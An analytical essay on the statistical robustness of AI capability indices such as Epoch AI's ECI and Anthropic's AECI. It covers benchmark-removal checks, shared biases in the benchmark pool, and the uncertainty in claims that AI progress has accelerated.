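Some newer indexes cover a single domain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind the general index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Ho and colleagues' pool contains only one cybersecurity benchmark, Cybench, so removing it would reveal little about progress in cybersecurity.

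Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026. On the Cyber-ECI, it is about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI does not give a growth rate for the index, so these figures do not show that cyber skills improve faster than others.

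The choice of benchmarks affected the comparison between these two models. Early comparisons suggested they were about equally good, partly because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks were close to saturation. The gap became clear after researchers released harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Epoch AI attributes much of the model's lead to large gains on those two benchmarks, on simulated networks built by the UK AI Security Institute, and on Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which tests attacks on blockchain programs. Removing all of them would probably shrink the lead, but that would not make it spurious, because the remaining benchmarks would include Cybench and CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scores near the maximum and has little room to show an advantage. Anyone running a leave-one-out check on the Cyber-ECI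 would therefore need to record how many unsaturated benchmarks remain in each refit.

### The worst case

A worst-case check searches for the benchmarks whose removal would weaken a conclusion most. Unlike the removals so far, it doesn't start with a reason to suspect particular benchmarks. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager developed this approach for data analysis in general. They ask how few data points an analyst would have to drop to overturn a result, such as the sign of an effect or its statistical significance.

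In the six-benchmark example, removing two benchmarks at random typically shifts the average by about 0.05. In the worst case, removing the two fastest lowers it by 0.10. An analyst can also count how many removals it takes to overturn a conclusion. The claim that the growth rate is at least 0.5 survives removing the fastest benchmark, which leaves the average at exactly 0.5, but fails when the two fastest are removed.

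The larger the pool of benchmarks, the more the worst-case removal differs from a typical random one. Suppose that the growth rate behaves like an average, that the benchmarks' individual rates follow a normal distribution, and that Ho and colleagues removed 10 of their 38 benchmarks. Removing four at random would then typically shift the growth rate by about 0.03 units a year. Removing the four with the highest rates would lower it by about 0.11, from 0.55 to 0.44, which is enough to overturn a claim that the frontier gains at least 0.45 units a year. Removing only the top three would leave the rate at about 0.47.

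Random draws are a poor way to find such a set. There are 73,815 ways to remove 4 benchmarks from 38, so 100 draws have about a 0.14% chance of including the worst one, and 1,000 draws have about a 1.4% chance. Trying every combination would take a little over four days on one processor, which is feasible if the work is split across several processors. Trying every way to remove 10 benchmarks would take one processor about 75 years.

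A shortcut makes larger removals practical. Broderick, Giordano and Meager approximate the influence of each data point, add up the influences of the most damaging ones, and then refit without them to check the prediction. With benchmarks, the analyst can measure each influence directly:

1. Remove each benchmark in turn and record the change in the growth rate.
2. Permanently remove the benchmark whose loss lowers the growth rate most.
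3. Measure the influences of the remaining benchmarks again.
4. Repeat until the conclusion fails or a set number of benchmarks has gone.
5. Run the search again for removals that raise the growth rate.

Finding four benchmarks this way takes 146 refits, or about 12 minutes, in each direction. Measuring the influences again after each removal matters because removing one benchmark can make another more important. The search can still miss two benchmarks that change the estimate little when removed separately but a lot when removed together, so trying all pairs at the first step is worth the extra hour.

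Finding four benchmarks whose removal overturns the conclusion proves that four are enough, but a search that finds none may have missed such a set. Each refit also has to pass the usual checks on links and minimum scores. Otherwise, the search may select removals that break the scale over those that reveal slower progress.

The analyst chooses the worst-case removals for their effect, so the resulting estimate is not an endpoint of a confidence interval, and the remaining pool may be one that no reasonable person would have chosen. Almost any estimate will change substantially if enough benchmarks are removed, so it matters how many removals were needed and whether there was an independent reason for them. A conclusion is in doubt if it fails when one contaminated benchmark is removed, but it has survived a severe test if it fails only without the 12 benchmarks, out of 38, that show the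 fastest progress, since excluding a third of the pool for that reason would be hard to defend.

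## What random removal cannot show about the benchmark pool

Random removal draws every subset from the same pool, so an error common to all the benchmarks appears in every refit. The estimated growth rate can therefore be wrong even if it barely changes from one refit to the next.

In the six-benchmark example, the growth rates run from 0.3 to 0.8 units a year and average 0.55. Adding 0.2 to every rate raises the average to 0.75. The average also rises by 0.2 in each of the 15 refits that leave out two benchmarks, so the standard deviation across them is still 0.054 and the corrected standard error is still 0.076. The 95% interval moves from 0.40–0.70 to 0.60–0.90. If the original rates were the true ones, the new interval would exclude the true average of 0.55, and the refits would show no sign of the error.

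A bias that affects only some of the benchmarks changes the spread, but it can make it smaller. The table shows three biases that each raise the average by 0.2.

| Change to the six growth rates | Average | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.076 |
| Add 0.2 to all six | 0.75 | 0.076 |
| Add 0.4 to the three slowest | 0.75 | 0.043 |
| Add 0.4 to the three fastest | 0.75 | 0.161 |

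Companies could easily produce the pattern in the third row by working hardest on the benchmarks where their models lag. The bias would then make the benchmarks agree more closely and the check look more reassuring.

Adding more benchmarks of the same kind makes the problem worse. Suppose the standard error is 0.094, as it would be if Ho and colleagues removed a quarter of the benchmarks, and the whole pool overstates the growth rate by 0.1. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true rate about 82% of the time. With four times as many benchmarks, the standard error would halve but the bias would stay at 0.1, so the interval would contain the true rate only 43% of the time.

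### A sample of tasks or a fixed list

The corrected interval is an estimate of progress beyond the benchmark pool only if the analyst treats the benchmarks as a random sample from a wider population of tasks. If the analyst treats them as a fixed list, there is no sampling error to estimate, and the spread across subsets only describes how much the growth rate would change if part of the list were missing.

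Statisticians connect these two readings with the finite population correction. It multiplies the standard error by

√(1 − n/N)

where n is the number of benchmarks in the pool and N is the number in the population. The table applies it to the same standard error of 0.094, with Ho and colleagues' median of 0.54 at the centre.

| Benchmarks in the population | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
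|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.094 | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| 380 | 0.089 | 0.37 to 0.71 |
| 76 | 0.066 | 0.41 to 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.45 to 0.63 |
| 38 (the pool itself) | 0 | 0.54 exactly |

Every row uses the same data. An analyst who thinks only about 50 benchmarks were ever worth including can defend a much narrower interval than one who wants to generalize to every task people might give an AI.

Psychologists have argued about the same choice for decades. If a researcher measures how quickly enough people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, even a small difference between the two lists will be statistically significant, but it may come from the particular words. To conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, the researcher also has to allow for the choice of words. Herbert Clark called failing to do this "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in a 1973 paper of that name.

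Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set that its developers could have written, which justifies putting a standard error on a model's score. This is often a reasonable approximation, because benchmark developers usually write or collect their questions by one procedure and could produce more.

It is hard to defend treating a pool of benchmarks as a random sample of all useful tasks, since nobody drew the pool that way. A claim about an index, such as that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, doesn't require this assumption because the pool can be treated as a fixed list. A claim that AI is getting better at intellectual work at a certain rate does require it, and therefore needs an argument that the benchmarks resemble that work.

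### How the pool came about

Epoch AI's selection rules favor economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated benchmarks, so the pool might differ from a random sample in these ways. Ho and colleagues add that the benchmarks Epoch AI runs itself have to be easy to run.

Each rule could affect the growth rate. Companies see widely used benchmarks as targets, so AI would tend to improve faster on them than on other tasks. The preference for unsaturated benchmarks may lower the growth rate. If models master a skill within months, its benchmark may saturate before Epoch AI considers adding it, and the pool would miss some of the fastest progress. Tasks that are easy to run usually have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. If AI improves faster on such tasks than on vaguer ones, the pool will overstate progress across work as a whole.

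These effects may partly cancel out, but random removal cannot show whether they do.

Ho and colleagues say that their pool is probably biased toward domains such as mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism and come nowhere near covering all economically useful tasks. The bias toward mathematics is stronger than one would expect from the number of mathematics tests, which make up only 4 of the 39 benchmarks in their data appendix. Epoch AI ran just five of the 39 itself, and three of those are mathematics tests: FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. Because Epoch AI tends to test the same models on all its in-house benchmarks, these three provide a disproportionate share of the links between models.

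The benchmark pool leaves out some kinds of work altogether. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) observes that most benchmarks so far have used narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs and solving mathematics problems. The exceptions it mentions include the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an AI's work on real projects from freelancing platforms with a human professional's, and Andon Café, in which an AI agent owns and runs an actual café. Neither was among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used. If progress on such work is slower, no selection from those 38 could lower the estimated growth rate to reflect it.

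### Benchmarks made in response to models

Critics of capability indexes argue that a trend in scores may partly reflect changes in the tests, even if the pool covers every subject. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models and have little reason to publish a test on which every model scores 0% or 100%, so the tests change as the models do.

The dates in Ho and colleagues' data appendix show how closely benchmarks and models have changed together. Of the 39 benchmarks, 16 are from 2022 or earlier, one is from 2023, and 22 are from 2024 or 2025. The evidence therefore comes largely from short questions about language, common sense and general knowledge for early models, and from harder tests for recent ones. Many of the harder tests involve coding, mathematics or long chains of reasoning, skills that companies were training models for at the time.

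After random removal, a typical subset of benchmarks still measures early progress mainly with old tests and recent progress mainly with new ones. If the newer tests emphasize what the newer models do best, recent capability scores will be too high in nearly every subset.

The score model can partly correct for changes in the tests. If new benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty than old ones, the fit can give them steeper slopes and keep the capability gaps the right size. But this works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. There is no strong reason to expect that of a geography game, a set of science questions and a software test, and the data are often too sparse to check.

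The penalty on large values could also distort estimates of progress. Suppose two recent models score 50% and 73% on a new benchmark, which puts them 1 unit apart on the logistic curve before dividing by the slope. If the true slope is 4, the capability gap is 0.25, but if the penalty lowers the estimated slope to 3, the gap becomes 0.33. If new benchmarks are generally steeper than old ones, the penalty would exaggerate recent gains throughout the pool. Refitting with a weaker penalty would show how large this effect is.

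Critics extend the argument to METR's time horizons, which many people treat as independent confirmation of the ECI trend. METR also combined short, simple tasks with longer, more complex ones, and longer tasks may separate models more sharply. Two models that complete a single step correctly 98% and 99% of the time are almost indistinguishable on a one-step task. On a task that requires 50 correct steps in a row, they succeed 36% and 61% of the time. If both measures moved from short tasks to long ones at about the same date, that shift could artificially produce the same change in trend in both.

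The critics describe a plausible mechanism but do not estimate how large its effect is. The tests' shift toward reasoning may also be appropriate. If long chains of reasoning matter more for valuable work than recalling facts, a capability score that shifts the same way reflects the skills people care about.

### Three ways to test the objection

One reply to the critics is that anyone who raises a doubt about measurement should also propose a test that could support or weaken it. Three suggestions have come from this exchange, and an analyst could combine all of them with random removal.

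The logistic curve determines how large a gain in capability corresponds to a given gain in score. Under this curve, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for 1.8 times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. Under a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the same rise counts for half as much. If switching curves changed the estimated growth rate a lot, the estimate would depend on an assumption that can't be settled with the data.

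Ho and colleagues found that the two curves predict the scores about equally well, but they do not report the growth rate from the straight-line fit, so this test still needs to be done. It would not test the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve shape, because both versions rely on it.

An analyst could delete every score where the model came out before the benchmark, and refit. Each remaining score would come from a benchmark that nobody could have designed around that model, because the model did not exist yet. The table shows how many of the 39 benchmarks would remain for each of four frontier models.

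| Model | Release | Benchmarks already published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 |

A much lower growth rate would suggest that the newer tests widen the gap between old and new models. But the deletions would also remove many of the links between models from different periods. FrontierMath, from February 2025, would keep no results for GPT-4 or o1. To separate the two effects, the analyst could delete equally many scores at random from the same benchmarks and compare the growth rates. Contamination also complicates interpretation, because the remaining scores are those where test questions had time to reach the training data. Ho and colleagues do not report a fit of this kind.

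Capability may affect benchmark scores differently for models built after the benchmark was published, because developers could train them on similar problems. The analyst can allow for this by multiplying each benchmark's slope by a common factor k whenever the model is newer than the benchmark. If k is close to 1, the slopes are about the same for older and newer models. If k is 1.2, a given gain in capability has a 20% larger effect on scores, measured in log-odds, for models newer than the benchmark.

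The fit can estimate k because models from the middle of the period were tested on benchmarks both older and newer than themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, is newer than 19 of the benchmarks and older than the other 20. Ho and colleagues kept each slope constant. The nearest published evidence is Zhu's comparison of models released before and after a benchmark came out. All three benchmarks with enough data failed it. Three benchmarks are too few to estimate the effect on a growth rate, but the result is a good reason to run the test on a larger pool.

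If the growth rate fell by half in one of these tests, the original figure would be hard to trust. But even if the rate barely changed, the estimate could still contain a bias common to all the benchmarks and curves. Even some of the critics expect the broad upward trend to remain if a different curve is used.

### What agreement between benchmarks can establish

Defenders of the ECI can point out that its benchmarks mostly agree, even across largely unrelated subjects such as coding, science and games. A quirk in one test could not produce the same trend in all three. The capability score also predicts a measurement from outside the pool.

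To check this, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR had published time horizons, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). Single benchmarks generally did worse. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, which is surprising because METR's tasks, like the benchmark's, are mostly software tasks.

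This is good evidence that combining benchmarks gives a better measure than relying on one. It is weaker evidence for the growth rate. Part of the correlation arises because both quantities rise over time, as with the correlation between benchmarks. The slope of the fitted line also adjusts to any growth rate. If every capability score were twice as large, the line would be half as steep and R² would still be 0.85.

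The comparison tests whether the scale is even. If the ECI exaggerated recent gains and METR's measure did not, the points would bend away from a straight line. But critics suspect that both measures have the same distortion, in which case the points would not bend. The straight line is therefore evidence against errors specific to the ECI, but not against errors that both measures share.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the agreement between benchmarks. Companies may work on each domain separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure every release improves in all of them. Alternatively, models may have a general ability, comparable to IQ in humans, that raises all the scores together.

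If a general ability drives the scores, skills that no benchmark covers should be improving too. If companies instead improve each domain separately, the benchmarks will show similar progress because companies care about all the domains tested, and neglected kinds of work could be improving slowly or not at all. Random removal would give a narrow spread in either case.

Tests on unfamiliar material can help to separate the explanations. AI systems have improved at Epoch AI's puzzles from an undisclosed game, which companies are unlikely to have trained their models on. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, which requires writing large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in less common programming languages as in common ones. Both results are some evidence for a general ability. But AI systems that repeatedly play a long strategy board game in EBR-bench have shown little or no sign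 of learning from experience. Many jobs depend on that kind of learning, and the ECI can rise without any progress at it.

### Comparison with work inside AI companies

Records of real work avoid some of these problems, because nobody chose the tasks to distinguish between models. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers. He estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16-minute estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

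Estimates converted from ECI scores to METR's scale are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, where the result is nearly nine hours instead of 16 minutes. Some of this gap was to be expected, because METR's task lengths are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam notes that a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. A factor of ten would reduce the difference for OpenAI to about threefold.

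As with gaps between domains, a constant gap would not affect the growth rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that the 80% time horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, seems at first to show rapid progress. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

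We can compare these figures with the benchmark trend if we assume, as METR does, that the log-odds of success fall linearly as the logarithm of task length rises. The table shows the task lengths at which the agents would then succeed 50% and 80% of the time, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
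| Task length for 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Task length for 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

According to Naam, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, seven months of progress should make the time horizon about three times as long. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, the time horizon would become nearly four times as long in the same seven months.

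The estimate for 50% success is therefore only a little behind the benchmarks, but the one for 80% is far behind, as Naam argues. The two differ because task length came to matter less. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, and by October it cut them by 37%. This may be because more of the remaining failures come from unclear goals or awkward tools, which can spoil a short task as easily as a long one. Benchmarks with clear instructions and automatic marking would miss most of those failures.

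The 80% estimate is also the less reliable of the two, because it extends the line from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Both estimates have a weakness similar to that of benchmark pools, because they depend on what researchers decide to give the agents. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that changes in those decisions may explain part of the improvement.

The effect could be large. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If those rates applied to tasks of two to four hours, moving 43% of the work from that kind of coding to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 23 percentage points, the entire reported increase. Researchers may just as well have started handing over harder problems as the agents improved, in which case the figures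 understate progress.

If each doubling counts as five ECI points at both success rates, the growth in OpenAI's internal results is equivalent to about 12 points a year at 50% success and 3 at 80%. Ho and colleagues' random-removal interval of 0.43 to 0.64 units a year corresponds to roughly 10 to 15 points a year. The agents' progress therefore matches the benchmark trend if succeeding half the time is enough, but falls well short if the work has to be reliable.

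## Checking a claim that progress has accelerated

A claim that progress has accelerated depends on the slope ratio, which is the later growth rate divided by the earlier one. Removing benchmarks at random can change this ratio a lot while barely changing the overall growth rate, because a rise in one of the two rates can offset a fall in the other.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier gained 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. Suppose the two periods are equally long, so the overall growth rate is the average of the two rates. The table adds two invented draws.

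| | Earlier rate | Later rate | Overall rate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 0.352 | 0.689 | 0.52 | 1.95 |
| First invented draw | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| Second invented draw | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 2.71 |

An analyst who recorded only the overall rate would see no difference between these draws. Ho and colleagues recorded that rate in their 100 random selections, but not the ratio, so their interval of 0.43 to 0.64 does not show how much the acceleration depends on which benchmarks are included.

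### The interval around a slope ratio

The slope on each side of the break is less certain than the overall slope because it is estimated from fewer models over a shorter period. If the models are evenly spaced and the break is in the middle, each slope's standard error is about 2.8 (√8) times that of the overall slope. Ho and colleagues' regression interval implies a standard error of 0.056 for the overall slope, which would become about 0.16 on each side. If progress did speed up, the standard error on each side would be lower than this, because the 0.056 would include scatter caused by fitting a single straight line through a bend.

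The uncertainty of a ratio is easiest to calculate from its natural logarithm. If the two rates have percentage errors r₁ and r₂, written as proportions, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately

SE = √(r₁² + r₂² − 2ρr₁r₂)

The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by it. If the two rates have independent errors of 15% each, SE is 0.21 and the factor is 1.52, so a ratio of 1.95 has an interval of about 1.3 to 3.0. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest acceleration to a tripling of the rate.

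The errors need not be independent, and their correlation makes a large difference.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the ratio | 95% interval around 1.95 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 27% | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| 0 | 21% | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 1.7 to 2.2 |

The two estimated rates are negatively correlated when the analyst makes the lines meet at the break, because a model near the break whose score is too high makes the earlier line steeper and the later one flatter. With evenly spaced models and a break in the middle, the correlation is −0.6. Errors that raise or lower both rates together produce a positive correlation.

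Ho and colleagues' random removal gives a rough idea of how much the choice of benchmarks could affect their ratio. This estimate again assumes that the periods are equally long, and that the choice of benchmarks causes independent errors of the same size in both rates. If Ho and colleagues removed half the benchmarks, the standard error of 0.054 for the overall rate implies 0.076 for each period. That is 22% of the earlier rate and 11% of the later one, and the interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 3.1. If they removed a quarter, the interval is 0.8 to 4.5, which includes 1, meaning no acceleration. Errors shared by the two periods would narrow these intervals, but an analyst would have to apply random removal to the ratio itself to find out how much of the error is shared.

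### Which errors cancel

An error in the scale's unit cancels completely. An error from a benchmark may partly cancel if the benchmark provides information about both periods, but it does not cancel if the benchmark provides information about only one.

Suppose six benchmarks, A to F, each imply a growth rate for one or both periods, and the analyst averages the available rates for each period. The earlier average is 0.35 and the later one is 0.75, a ratio of 2.14. The last column shows the ratio after removing each benchmark in turn.

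| Benchmark | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | none | 1.88 |
| B | 0.4 | none | 2.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.18 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.22 |
| E | none | 0.5 | 2.38 |
| F | none | 0.9 | 2.00 |

D shows by far the fastest progress in both periods, but removing it changes the ratio by only 0.08, because both averages fall. Removing A changes the ratio by more than three times as much, because only the earlier average changes.

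In real data, benchmarks become one-sided mainly because they are too easy or too hard. An old, saturated benchmark shows little about the later growth rate, and a new one on which every earlier model scores about 0% shows little about the earlier rate. A further problem for the later period is that models are still overtaking its benchmarks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

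One-sided benchmarks can also make progress appear to accelerate when it has not. If the fit underestimates the slopes of all the new benchmarks by 20%, it overestimates recent capability gaps by 25%, so a true ratio of 1.56 would appear as 1.95. Random removal would not reveal this error, because the remaining new benchmarks would share it.

### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues arrived at April 2024 by fitting a line with one break to the frontier models and taking the break date that fit best. They count an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold, in this case 2. Their ratio of 1.95 was just below it, but that difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the ratio.

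In a typical simulation used to test the method, 600 models appear over ten years, 30 benchmarks get steadily harder, and each model has results on a random quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

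The method also gave many false alarms. In simulations without acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and length of the data. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation, not as proof.

An alarm from such a method should change an analyst's mind only moderately. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance of a real doubling, and the method detects every real doubling. If the false-alarm rate is 38%, an alarm should raise that estimate to 47%. The estimate would rise to 70% at the lowest false-alarm rate (14%) and to 38% at the highest (54%).

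The real false-alarm rate could be higher than the simulated one. Each simulated model has results on a random selection of benchmarks, which provides plenty of links between old and new ones, whereas real models mostly have results on benchmarks from around their own time. The simulations also give each model a single capability, so they leave out the possibility that new benchmarks favor the skills of recent models.

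Searching for the date of the break makes false alarms more likely, because the best-fitting date may be the one at which random errors look most like a bend. Suppose seven frontier models appear at six-month intervals and the true growth rate is 0.5 units a year throughout. All the scores are exact except the last, which is 0.1 too high. The later the break is placed, the more this error raises the slope ratio. The ratio is 1.12 if the later line covers the last four models, 1.20 if it covers the last three, and 1.40 if it covers only the last two.

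Estimates of the 2024 acceleration depend on the data used and how the models are divided. When Ho and colleagues included results from before 2023, the break moved to mid-2024 and the ratio fell to about 1.7. Epoch AI finds a ratio of 1.9 for the ECI, also with a break in April 2024, but only 1.4 for METR's time horizon, with a break in October 2024. Dividing the models by type gives a higher ratio of 2.3, since Epoch AI reports that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

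All these ratios are above 1, which supports the view that something changed in 2024. But three of the estimates use largely the same benchmark results, so they are not independent. The time horizon is the most independent of the measures, and it gives the smallest ratio.

### Four measures and eight curves

In a study published in April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well different curves predict later results, instead of relying on one estimated break. It used four measures of capability:

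- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed one break if the data favored it. The other five curved upward smoothly, from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

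A curve with more adjustable numbers will almost always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one more result, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. Before comparing the curves, it chose prediction error over the next six months as its main criterion.

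Epoch AI also reached the same main conclusions with four versions of the data. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values. One of these drew straight lines between successive records, so that frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress.

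The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three measures. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. Several of the smooth curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

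An analyst can easily mistake the jump for a steeper trend. Suppose seven models appear at six-month intervals and improve by 0.5 units a year, with a single additional jump of 0.4 units between the fourth and fifth models. Separate lines through the first four and the last three have the same slope, so the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1. If the analyst places the break one model too early, the later line includes the fourth model and the ratio becomes 1.48, even though the underlying rate never changed.

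Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

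If the unusual conditions are responsible, the acceleration is limited to the kinds of task that companies train for, but if the short history is responsible, WeirdML provides little evidence either way. Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that show acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

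Epoch AI tested whether its ranking of the curves was stable by dropping one observation at a time, or a continuous 10% of the daily values. It counted a curve among the best if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these tests. With 20 or fewer observations, one win is enough. This generous rule helps explain why several curves counted among the best.

Dropping one model from the trend tests the influence of individual models, not of benchmarks, because the other models' scores stay the same. If new benchmarks exaggerate recent gains, the exaggeration remains in every one of these tests. Comparing four measures varies the benchmarks, but only coarsely, and the measures overlap. The mathematics index and the ECI both include FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. Randomly removing benchmarks would therefore be a useful addition to the study, especially for the ECI.

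### Anthropic's models since late 2025

A newer claim is that progress accelerated again after the 2024 acceleration. Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the break date chosen. The highest ratio is 2.3 times the lowest, so the choice of date alone creates as wide a range as the 95% interval in the example with 15% errors.

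METR then investigated the claim with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main benchmark result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

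Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This wider range is a judgment based on all the evidence, not a 95% confidence interval.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a standard error of about 16%. If that error reflects only the choice of models, the choice of benchmarks would add to it. For example, an independent error of 15% from the choice of benchmarks would widen the interval to about 1.2 to 2.9. If METR's calculation already varies the benchmarks, the interval already includes this error and does not need to be widened.

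The results also depend on other decisions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. The low end is well below the 95% interval and would mean almost no acceleration, so these decisions add uncertainty that the interval does not cover.

Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison across developers less informative.

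Epoch AI's data give less support for a second acceleration. Its ECI frontier rose in a straight line from September 2024 to September 2026, its latest data. Differences in benchmarks may partly explain why Epoch AI's index disagrees with Anthropic's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while high-end mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. If he is right, each index could be accurate about the skills it measures. Applying random removal to each index would show whether the choice of benchmarks can fully explain the disagreement.

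The indexes also include different models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Thezvi's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

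That argument relies on a few models at the end of the series, where errors have the most influence on the later slope. Dating these models inconsistently can also exaggerate the acceleration. Suppose that the earlier rate is 15 points a year and that Anthropic's models gain 25 points in the following year, so the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.67. If the analyst dates released models by their release but the newest model by the end of its training, two months before it would have come out, the 25 points seem to take ten months and the ratio rises to 2. Dating every model the same way avoids this error.

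METR acknowledges that the AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio even if the current rate were normal. The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling but hard to interpret. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

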